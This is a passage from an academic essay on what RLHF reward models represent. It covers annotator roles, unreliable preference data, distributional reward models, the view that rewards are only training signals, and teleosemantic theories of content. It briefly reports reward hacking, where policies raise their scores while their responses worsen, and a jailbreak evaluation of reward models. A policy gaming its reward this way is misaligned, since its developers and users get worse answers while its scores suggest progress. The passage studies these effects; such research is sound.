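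Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains offensive words. Most annotators prefer a response that quotes the lyrics in full, but the developer would not, and the reward model gives that response a high score. If the annotators' role is to extend the developer's judgement, the score is wrong. If they are evidence of what the community finds offensive, the score may be right, as long as they resemble the community. If they have authority, the developer has a reason to accept the result despite disagreeing with it. But if the question is about the correct dose of a medicine, both the annotators and the developer could be wrong.

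Companies have used annotators in different ways. Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences. These researchers tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic researchers that year let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classes OpenAI's approach as extension and Anthropic's as evidence, though both had features that fit another role. For instance, Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which made the annotators' judgements less independent.

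Annotators may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that an annotator could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If annotators interpret the instruction differently, their interpretations become part of the hidden context. Coyne recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately, giving annotators a suitable role for each. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question about roles.

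### Whether the choices express preferences

Annotators may also answer without having any relevant preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often enough to undermine the usual interpretation of preference data. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. They call an answer a non-attitude if the person has no real opinion, and a constructed preference if the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Other answers are measurement artefacts, such as those from people who misread the task. Only the remaining answers reflect genuine preferences, which may be weak.

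Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and response were exactly the same both times. One annotator rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

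The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. They also relied on their own view of whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer one rating to another.

They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to the paired request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Three pairs are limited evidence for a general conclusion, but the example shows how much wording can matter.

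A defender of the estimation view can reply that training averages out random answers. Suppose 80% of annotators with a real opinion prefer response A to response B, but half of all answers are coin flips. Annotators then choose A 65% of the time. The gap between the scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.62, but A still scores higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. However, averaging preserves the order only if the unreliable answers don't lean in one direction.

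In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The evidence also comes from ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone whose use of the scale drifts may still choose the same response each time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

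Annotators can each be consistent and still be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own interpretation reliably. Asking each of them the same question twice would not reveal the difference.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues treat a constructed preference as a weak signal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then chooses. A preference between two options shows which one the person ranked higher, but not why.

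The inconsistent ratings of the answer about Kanye West fit this model. The annotator may have valued both balance and directness throughout, but weighed them differently on the two occasions, which changed their preference. A reward model trained on the ratings would receive only the results of this weighing, so it might generalise to new answers in ways the annotator would reject.

People may also be unable to weigh some values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these options and still not consider them equally good. If two options are equal, a slight improvement to one should settle the choice, but it may not help a person who can't compare them. Preference data doesn't record this difference when annotators have to choose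 one response. If their choices split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model gives both responses the same score, whether the annotators found them equally good or couldn't compare them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating a judgement by one standard as an overall preference. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two responses may prefer the other one overall. This objection counts against the claim that scores estimate what people prefer, but not against the narrower claim that they summarise people's answers to a particular question.

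### How closely reward models match people

If reward models summarise their annotators' judgements, they should balance competing considerations in roughly the way their annotators do. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tested this on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", they had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed the principle, if either did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In those cases, the annotator's choice shows which principles took priority.

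Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to rank the principles for the human annotators and for each reward model, then counted the pairs of principles that were ordered differently in the two rankings. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. The reward models they trained on HH-RLHF differed from its annotators on 14% and 21%, and those they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF differed on about 16%. Popular reward models whose training also included other data differed more, on 28% and 36%. This is good evidence that a reward model picks up its annotators' priorities, although the match isn't exact. For example, respect for non-Western views ranked much lower for one reward model than for the annotators.

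Training with these reward models did not bring Buyl and colleagues' language models closer to the annotators' priorities. On HH-RLHF, one language model differed from the annotators on 69% of pairs before training and 71% after, and the other on 39% before and 44% after. A reward model can therefore summarise its annotators' judgements fairly well without bringing the policy's priorities closer to theirs.

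The researchers also looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. Human annotators chose the other response in 28.9% of these cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the reward models did so in about 22% and 13% of cases. A plausible explanation is that training averages out some of the annotators' more idiosyncratic choices. Buyl and colleagues call choices against the principles arbitrary, but the annotators were not working from these 21 principles, and the measure relies on GPT-4o's interpretation of them. In Coyne's terms, the choices would be errors only if the annotators' job was to apply those principles.

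Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models match in the wider population. Elle tested seven publicly available reward models, mostly in 2024, by having them score each possible answer to survey questions. Elle then converted the scores to percentages, which gave a distribution of "opinions" for each model, and compared these distributions with the answers of different demographic groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' match with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The match varied more between models than between demographic groups.

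The models nevertheless tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On questions from US opinion surveys, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67. The average was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for groups based on citizenship. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt made little difference, so developers can't easily turn a summary of one group's opinions into a summary of another's.

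These results don't show that the models learned the opinions of the groups they matched best. A reward model that scored every answer about equally would come closest to whichever groups were most evenly divided, and several such models would rank the groups in much the same order. Elle also compared the models with survey respondents rather than with the annotators who supplied their training data, so Buyl and colleagues' comparison tests more directly whether reward models summarise their annotators' judgements.

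### Modelling the disagreement

Researchers who want to keep treating reward models as measurements can respond by measuring disagreement too. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

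P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given number. A large s means that the value of a response varies a great deal with the hidden context.

This version can fit the earlier example in which 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. One fit gives A a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 10, and gives B and C means of 0.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The formula predicts that about 60% of annotators will prefer A to B, about 60% will prefer A to C, and nearly everyone will prefer B to C. A's standard deviation is large because some annotators rank it first and others rank it last. A developer who goes by the mean will favour A, while one who wants to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike will favour B. With an ordinary reward model, the pooling rule determines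 which response is favoured without the developer noticing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model was not told which comparisons were which. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in value that was due to the responses themselves rather than to hidden context. Using normal distributions, they found a share of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. The share fell to 0.53 for the combined data, which showed that the method had detected a source of disagreement the researchers already knew about.

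They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. For a distributional model that could assign probabilities to a fixed set of values, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers used its average. The rate fell to 13.4% when they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, because this method is cautious about responses on which the two criteria disagree. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

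The method doesn't remove every difficulty with pooling. The version with normal distributions still can't fit a cycle, because in that version more than half of annotators can prefer A to B only if A has the higher mean. A wide range also doesn't show why annotators disagree. It could come from two groups with opposing values, from people who change their minds, or from people who answer at random because they have no opinion. Researchers could separate some of these cases by asking the same annotators the same questions again, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated questions.

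## The view that a reward model is only a training signal

On the deflationary view, a reward model is a tool for changing a policy, and developers should judge it by the policy that results. It doesn't have to measure anything, whereas giving each response a range of values still treats it as a measurement of what people value or how they judge. A reward model might make a policy more helpful without representing helpfulness, just as a whetstone sharpens knives without representing sharpness. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whose preferences it represents.

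### "Preference model" and "reward model"

Some developers call these networks preference models, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the name "reward model" because the network serves as a target for optimisation, not an accurate representation of human values. They trace the mismatch between target and values to the method's mixed origins. Its optimisation techniques come from control engineering, where a designer can write down a cost, such as a machine's energy use, and a best result exists. The word "reward" comes from research on animal learning. Costs and rewards are supposed to give a fixed number for each situation and action, while people's preferences drift over time. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist, and treat them as a convenient way to summarise habits, norms and legal constraints.

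Lambert and colleagues consider the content of a reward model important. They want outsiders to examine reward models because developers use them to encode values into AI systems.

In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert distinguishes more sharply between reward models and preference models. Chatbot companies could train a network on users' behaviour, such as closing the tab halfway through an answer or clicking to regenerate it. Lambert argues that this network would be a model of reward, because it would score how good an outcome is for the whole system of chatbot and user, whereas a preference model would capture what an individual user wants. Calling the network a preference model would be like using that name for the system that picks people's TikTok videos. This is still a claim about what the score represents,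 so it gives less support than it first appears to for the view that a reward model is only a training signal.

In another post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert gave a publicly available reward model a sentence one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, and "I love to walk the dog, what" scored −0.201. These scores do not clearly reflect anyone's preferences, but annotators normally compare whole responses, so the preference data contains little information about fragments. Lambert wants researchers to audit reward models partly to show that they encode "a specific notion of reward" instead of human preferences.

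### What reward does to a policy

A more theoretical argument for the deflationary view starts from how reinforcement learning works. In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the probability of the response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give the rate at which training without a KL penalty changes each logit:

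rate of change = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is the current probability of the response, and the average is over everything the policy might produce. The score only determines how far and in which direction the policy's weights move, and the policy doesn't receive the score as an input.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Turner predicts that trained agents will not primarily value reward itself. The essay also claims that reward's effect is to reinforce some computations over others, so it doesn't express how good an outcome is. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which include proximal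 policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes a similar point by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs, rather than to the usual image of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Someone tells 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. After many generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever received a biscuit. This kind of selection also favours anything that accompanies the rewarded behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right.

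These arguments mostly concern the policy. They show that a policy need not represent the reward that shaped it, which leaves open whether the reward model represents anything. The breeder in the analogy had to judge which dogs were sitting, and that judgement was about the dogs' posture even though the dogs never knew they were being judged.

Turner's second claim, that reward does not express relative goodness, is more relevant to what a reward model represents, but it describes how a score trains the policy. Turner adds that a loss works in much the same way as a reward, by reshaping the network it updates. If so, training the reward model on comparisons may have strengthened any computation that helped predict annotators' choices, including one that tracks length. The argument therefore gives us a reason not to assume that a reward model represents preferences, but it doesn't suggest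 that the model represents nothing.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate reward model isn't always better, although it should be if a reward model's purpose is to estimate preferences. The paper defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and reward variance as how much the scores differ among the responses that a particular policy tends to produce.

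Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of two responses to a prompt, each half the time. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001, and its scores differ widely only for responses that the policy almost never produces. Both models may rank every pair correctly, but the second model's scores for the two common responses are so close to their average that they hardly change the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. In this example, that lower bound is about 12 times higher for the second model.

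They also proved that a reward model that ranks nearly every pair incorrectly can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. It only has to score one good response far above the others, and it can rank the rest backwards.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used the public reward model ArmoRM to stand in for human preferences. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. This gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For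 the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the five learned reward models raised the score more than training with ArmoRM directly.

The table shows how closely each property was correlated with improvement after one pass.

| Property of the reward model | Rise in the score used for training | Rise in the ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
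| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The correlations are negative partly because the study deliberately included an accurate model with low variance, and they come from only a handful of reward models. The last row also counts against an extreme deflationary view, because the best predictor of real improvement combined variance with accuracy. It therefore matters whether the scores move the policy in the right direction. Razin and colleagues add that inaccurate reward models are more prone to reward hacking, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. With enough training, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall.

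Shang and colleagues also show that a wrong score can help training. Suppose the best response has a true value of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many poor responses with a value of −1 share the remaining 79%. The average value is −0.62. If the scores are correct, the mediocre response's logit rises about 18 times faster than the best response's, because the policy produces it much more often. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response's logit rises.

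They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once (one constraint might be starting the response with a verb). The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it got half marks for meeting one, but learned both when it got no marks for meeting just one. Half marks didn't always train the model better, even though they may describe a response's quality more accurately.

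### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known rankings. Frick, Li and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that accuracy predicted people's preferences among language models trained with the reward models better than other measures did. More recent results depend heavily on how developers use the reward model.

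Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick one correct response from four. They tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates several responses and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their performance on this task.

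The result was different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored around 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement if they came from a different line of base models than the policy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

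Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They also designed versions of accuracy that ignore ranking errors unlikely to harm training. These usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

These weak correlations may partly reflect a poor choice of test questions. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies, then tested the policies on multilingual and cultural tasks. The reward models' accuracy on a multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a new cultural-awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark, which tests whether reward models can judge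 responses for individual users, predicts policy quality much better than other benchmarks.

A reward model's reasons for making the right choice also matter. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing a response. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical. The reward model picks the sympathetic answer but gives the bullet points as its reason.

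Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other got much worse even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the reward model that produced the worse policy gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. Across all the reward models they used for training, accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

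These correlations come from a small group of related models, and another language model judged which reasons were sound. A written reason may also differ from what produced the choice. Still, the result counts against the view that the content of a reward model doesn't matter. Two reward models that make the same choices on a benchmark can have very different effects if one responds to sympathy and the other to bullet points.

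### What it takes to predict a policy

A deflationist might reply that we need only the scores. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) comes close to showing this. Its method predicts the policy that training on a new reward function would produce, without doing the training. It starts with several policies already trained from the same base on other rewards. Each policy implies a reward, which can be calculated by inverting the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The method scores a small sample of responses with the new function, finds the weighted combination of implied rewards that best matches those scores, and combines the policies using the same weights.

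Hamidieh and colleagues used five policies trained on smaller reward models to predict the effect of training a small language model on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the real policy's gain in reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run was. Nothing in the calculation refers to what people prefer. In another experiment, they trained 20 policies on different programmed rewards, such as vocabulary diversity and readability. The policies varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did, so some differences between reward functions may have little effect on the resulting policies.

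The method works less well when the new reward would push a policy in a direction that the existing policies don't cover. Hamidieh and colleagues also haven't tested whether it can predict unintended effects, such as rare failures that don't appear in the sample. To anticipate those, a developer has to know how the function would score responses it hasn't scored yet. A general description of what the function favours might provide this, unlike a list of past scores.

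OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a case where such a description was useful. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with the words higher.

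OpenAI designed the signal to encourage a playful style, and a developer who knew only that would have had little reason to expect goblins. Knowing that the signal scored creature words higher helped explain the habit and identify what to change, so OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. This explanation was incomplete, because mentions of goblins also rose in responses without the Nerdy personality, where the signal did not apply. OpenAI attributes that rise to reinforcement learning spreading the habit beyond its original setting, and to the reuse of the model's own outputs as training examples.

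Deflationists therefore need some account of a reward function's content to predict or explain its effects, but the account can be modest. Saying that a score rises with creature words or bullet points attributes content only in the weak sense that the score carries information about these features. It doesn't imply that any annotator likes these features, or that the score estimates what people want.

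Deflationists have a harder time explaining what makes a reward model faulty. They can point to the bad policy it produced, but they then need a standard for judging the policy. Razin et al. and Shang et al. used ArmoRM's scores for this, and other studies use benchmarks or people's judgements. A deflationist can accept these as standards for the policy without claiming that the reward model represents them. On this account, OpenAI's signal was faulty because it didn't do what OpenAI had designed it to do.

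## Whether training history fixes what a reward model represents

A deflationist can say that OpenAI's "Nerdy" signal was faulty because it didn't do what OpenAI had designed it to do. Similarly, some philosophers hold that a state represents something because it has a certain function, and that it has that function because of its past. If they are right, a full explanation of what a reward model represents has to include what its training selected for. Other philosophers look at how a system is organised and used now, although some of them also need its history to say what counts as success.

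### Content from selection

Philosophers developed teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on function, partly to explain error, which is hard to do if a mental state simply represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Paper has now caused the state that cats usually cause, so the state would represent "cats or crumpled paper", and the person would have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

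Functions help because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the function of every heart, even a diseased one that can't pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of standing for cats even when paper triggers it. Most teleosemanticists accept that functions can come from learning as well as from biological evolution.

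Teleosemanticists often use the frog as a test case for their theories. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet on a wire.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state represents whatever had to be true in the past for the systems that use it, which Millikan calls its consumers, to benefit the organism by using it. The state that makes a frog snap represents frog food, because snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* applies the idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard.

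In Karen Neander's theory, what a state represents depends instead on what the system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. Neander concludes that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at a large, looming object has.

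Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines a system's history with its present organisation. The system must reliably reach some outcome from different starting points, and its past must explain why it does. The outcome may have helped its ancestors reproduce, helped the system itself survive, brought feedback from which it learned, or been one that someone designed it to produce. Content then comes from whatever relation between internal states and the world explains how the system reaches the outcome. For the frog, Shea settles on "flyish", a deliberately loose term covering both flies and flying, nutritious objects. Because learning from feedback is enough, Shea's account extends to neural networks more easily than one that requires evolution.

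### Content from structure and use

Structural accounts start from how maps work. A map can represent a town because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Similarly, in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, certain cells are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Relations between the cells therefore match relations between the places, and in several models of route planning, rats use this match to find short routes.

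Such matches are easy to find, however. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Large AI models have also been found to organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, but Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this similarity can't show what any internal state represents, or how the model could be wrong about it. They also cite work by Gröger and colleagues in which much of the similarity disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

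Most structural accounts therefore require the system to exploit the match. Williams divides this into two conditions: the system's processing must be sensitive to its internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match something outside it.

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gives some evidence of sensitivity. They found that a language model answers a question about Poland's capital partly by adding a list of numbers to its internal state, which changes the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers where the model would otherwise have answered "China", it tended to answer "Beijing". Adding the numbers had no effect in 37% of cases.

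Establishing whether success depends on the match is harder, because we first need to know the system's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people hadn't heard. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses training history to decide which task the system has, counting outcomes as successful if they are the kind that strengthened the system's tendencies in the past.

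Other theorists set the standard without using history. Williams notes that Jacqueline Harding, who proposed tests for representation in language models, lets researchers stipulate the task. Bence Nanay holds that a trait of an organism has whatever functions would contribute to the organism's fitness. Shea objects that theories of this general kind produce too many functions, because almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances.

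### What the training loss selects for

These theories can be compared on a single case. Suppose annotators had preferred the longer of the two answers about autumn leaves, the one with the imaginary "autumn hormone", and a reward model trained on their choices gives that answer a high score. The score is an error if it represents quality, but correct if it represents what annotators choose.

The training loss favours the reading on which the score is correct, because the quality of a response affects the loss only through the annotator's choice. Suppose annotators choose the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, and a longer but worse answer in the other 20. If a score gives the better answer the same lead every time, its average loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when that lead is log 4, or about 1.39. If length identifies the 20 exceptions, a score that also uses length can bring the loss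 close to zero. So when annotators predictably choose the worse answer, training strengthens whatever predicts their choice.

Shea's account leads to the same conclusion because it determines what a state represents by the relation that most directly explains success. The frog's internal state correlates with a pattern of light on its retina, but this helps explain how the frog catches flies only because the light correlates with flies. Similarly, a correlation between scores and quality lowers the loss only because annotators tend to choose better answers, whereas a correlation between scores and their choices lowers it directly.

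A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, however much the pellet looked like a fly, whereas a reward model that scores the autumn-hormone answer highly gets a lower loss if annotators chose that answer, even if it is false. This difference in where the feedback comes from counts against a reply that a defender of the quality reading might make, that the annotator is only an intermediate link, like the light between the fly and the frog.

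We can also apply Williams's method to reward models, although Williams discusses language models and mentions reward models only as stand-ins for human reviewers. When a language model learns to predict text, a probable next word lowers the loss whether or not it makes the sentence true, so Williams concludes that the model's task is prediction. In RLHF, however, people judge a language model's answers partly on whether they are true, so the resulting policy's task includes truth. In this respect, a reward model is more like the text predictor than like the policy, because the loss only compares its scores with annotators' choices between responses, and nobody judges whether the scores themselves are true.

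Some state inside the network might still represent quality. Williams imagines a language model imitating someone bad at geography. The model might first represent the correct capital and then change its answer to a wrong one. A reward model might likewise estimate whether an answer is accurate and then adjust for the annotators' preference for longer answers.

To test such possibilities, Williams suggests changing how closely an internal state matches each candidate and seeing which change affects success more. Chen and colleagues did part of this with two language models. They shifted the models' internal states away from a city's true coordinates, which made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they didn't test a rival explanation, such as which place names tend to occur together in text. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a reward model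 by strengthening an internal state's match with an answer's accuracy and, separately, with how confident the answer sounds, then comparing how much each change improves predictions of annotators' choices.

### Why teleosemanticists disagree about the score

Not every teleosemantic theory supports the choice reading, because selection usually works through a chain of causes. Fodor argued that if all the flies in a frog's environment were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things were flies, we could equally well say that evolution selected frogs for detecting either one. The usual reply is that selection is causal, so it can distinguish properties that always occur together. For example, hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for the thumping sound they make as they pump. But this reply doesn't help when several properties all contributed to selection.

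Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that alters haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, so the antelopes can live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture and survive better. Every step helped to preserve the gene. Similarly, a state inside a reward model may have detected length, which helped the model predict annotators' choices and so lowered the loss. The developer may then have used the model to train a policy that people liked, and therefore used the model again. Each theory picks out a different part of such a chain.

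None of these philosophers was writing about reward models, so the last two columns of the table extend their theories to a new case.

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | What the score might represent | The high score for the long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Features of the text that the network detects, such as length | Correct |
| Millikan | Frog food | Quality, if the reward model's use succeeded when it rewarded good answers | Error |
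| Shea, with a function from learning | Something flyish | The annotators' choice | Correct |
| Shea, with a function from design | Not applicable | Whatever the developer designed the score to track | Error, if that was quality |

Millikan's theory could support the quality reading because policy training uses the score. Making a response more likely is appropriate only if the response is good, just as running up a tree is appropriate only if there is a leopard. But the theory could support this reading only if the reward model has a record of successful use. A developer who discards a reward model after training one policy with it has not selected it for its effects on policies.

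Shea's account allows both readings because a reward model has a history of both learning and design. Shea acknowledges that different sources of function can conflict. For instance, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, although this does nothing for its survival. Design also explains why a guided missile that reliably lands a kilometre north of its target has misrepresented its location. A developer who built a reward model to identify good answers could call the high score an error for the same reason. Whether the score is an error would then depend on the developer's intentions, which may be unclear, as they are when annotators don't know whether to apply company policy or their own opinions. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed.

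Philosophers have been trying to resolve this kind of indeterminacy for more than thirty years. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* observes that it has helped create the impression that the whole project of explaining content in natural terms might fail. Bergman is less worried, arguing in *Should the Teleosemanticist Be Afraid of Semantic Indeterminacy?* (2021) that some representations really are indeterminate, much as some words are vague. If that is true of reward models, there may be no fact about whether the high score is an error. We could still say that the score matches the annotators' choice but not the quality of the answer.

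### Whether training points to the world or to people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies teleosemantics to language models, focusing on their history of selection. It concludes that after initial training on text, a model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training (fine-tuning) redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in annotations of the model's outputs. The paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned.

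If the same is true of reward models, the high score for the autumn-hormone answer is correct, because it reflects what annotators believed. But an annotator can click the wrong button, and the loss uses the click rather than the belief. The argument that a reward model represents annotators' beliefs rather than the world therefore also seems to show that it represents their recorded choices rather than their beliefs, unless something else in the training history determines that it represents beliefs.

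Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. In Cojocariu's view, teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that because people can freely alter the training text and ratings, nothing guarantees that a model's connection to the world will hold.

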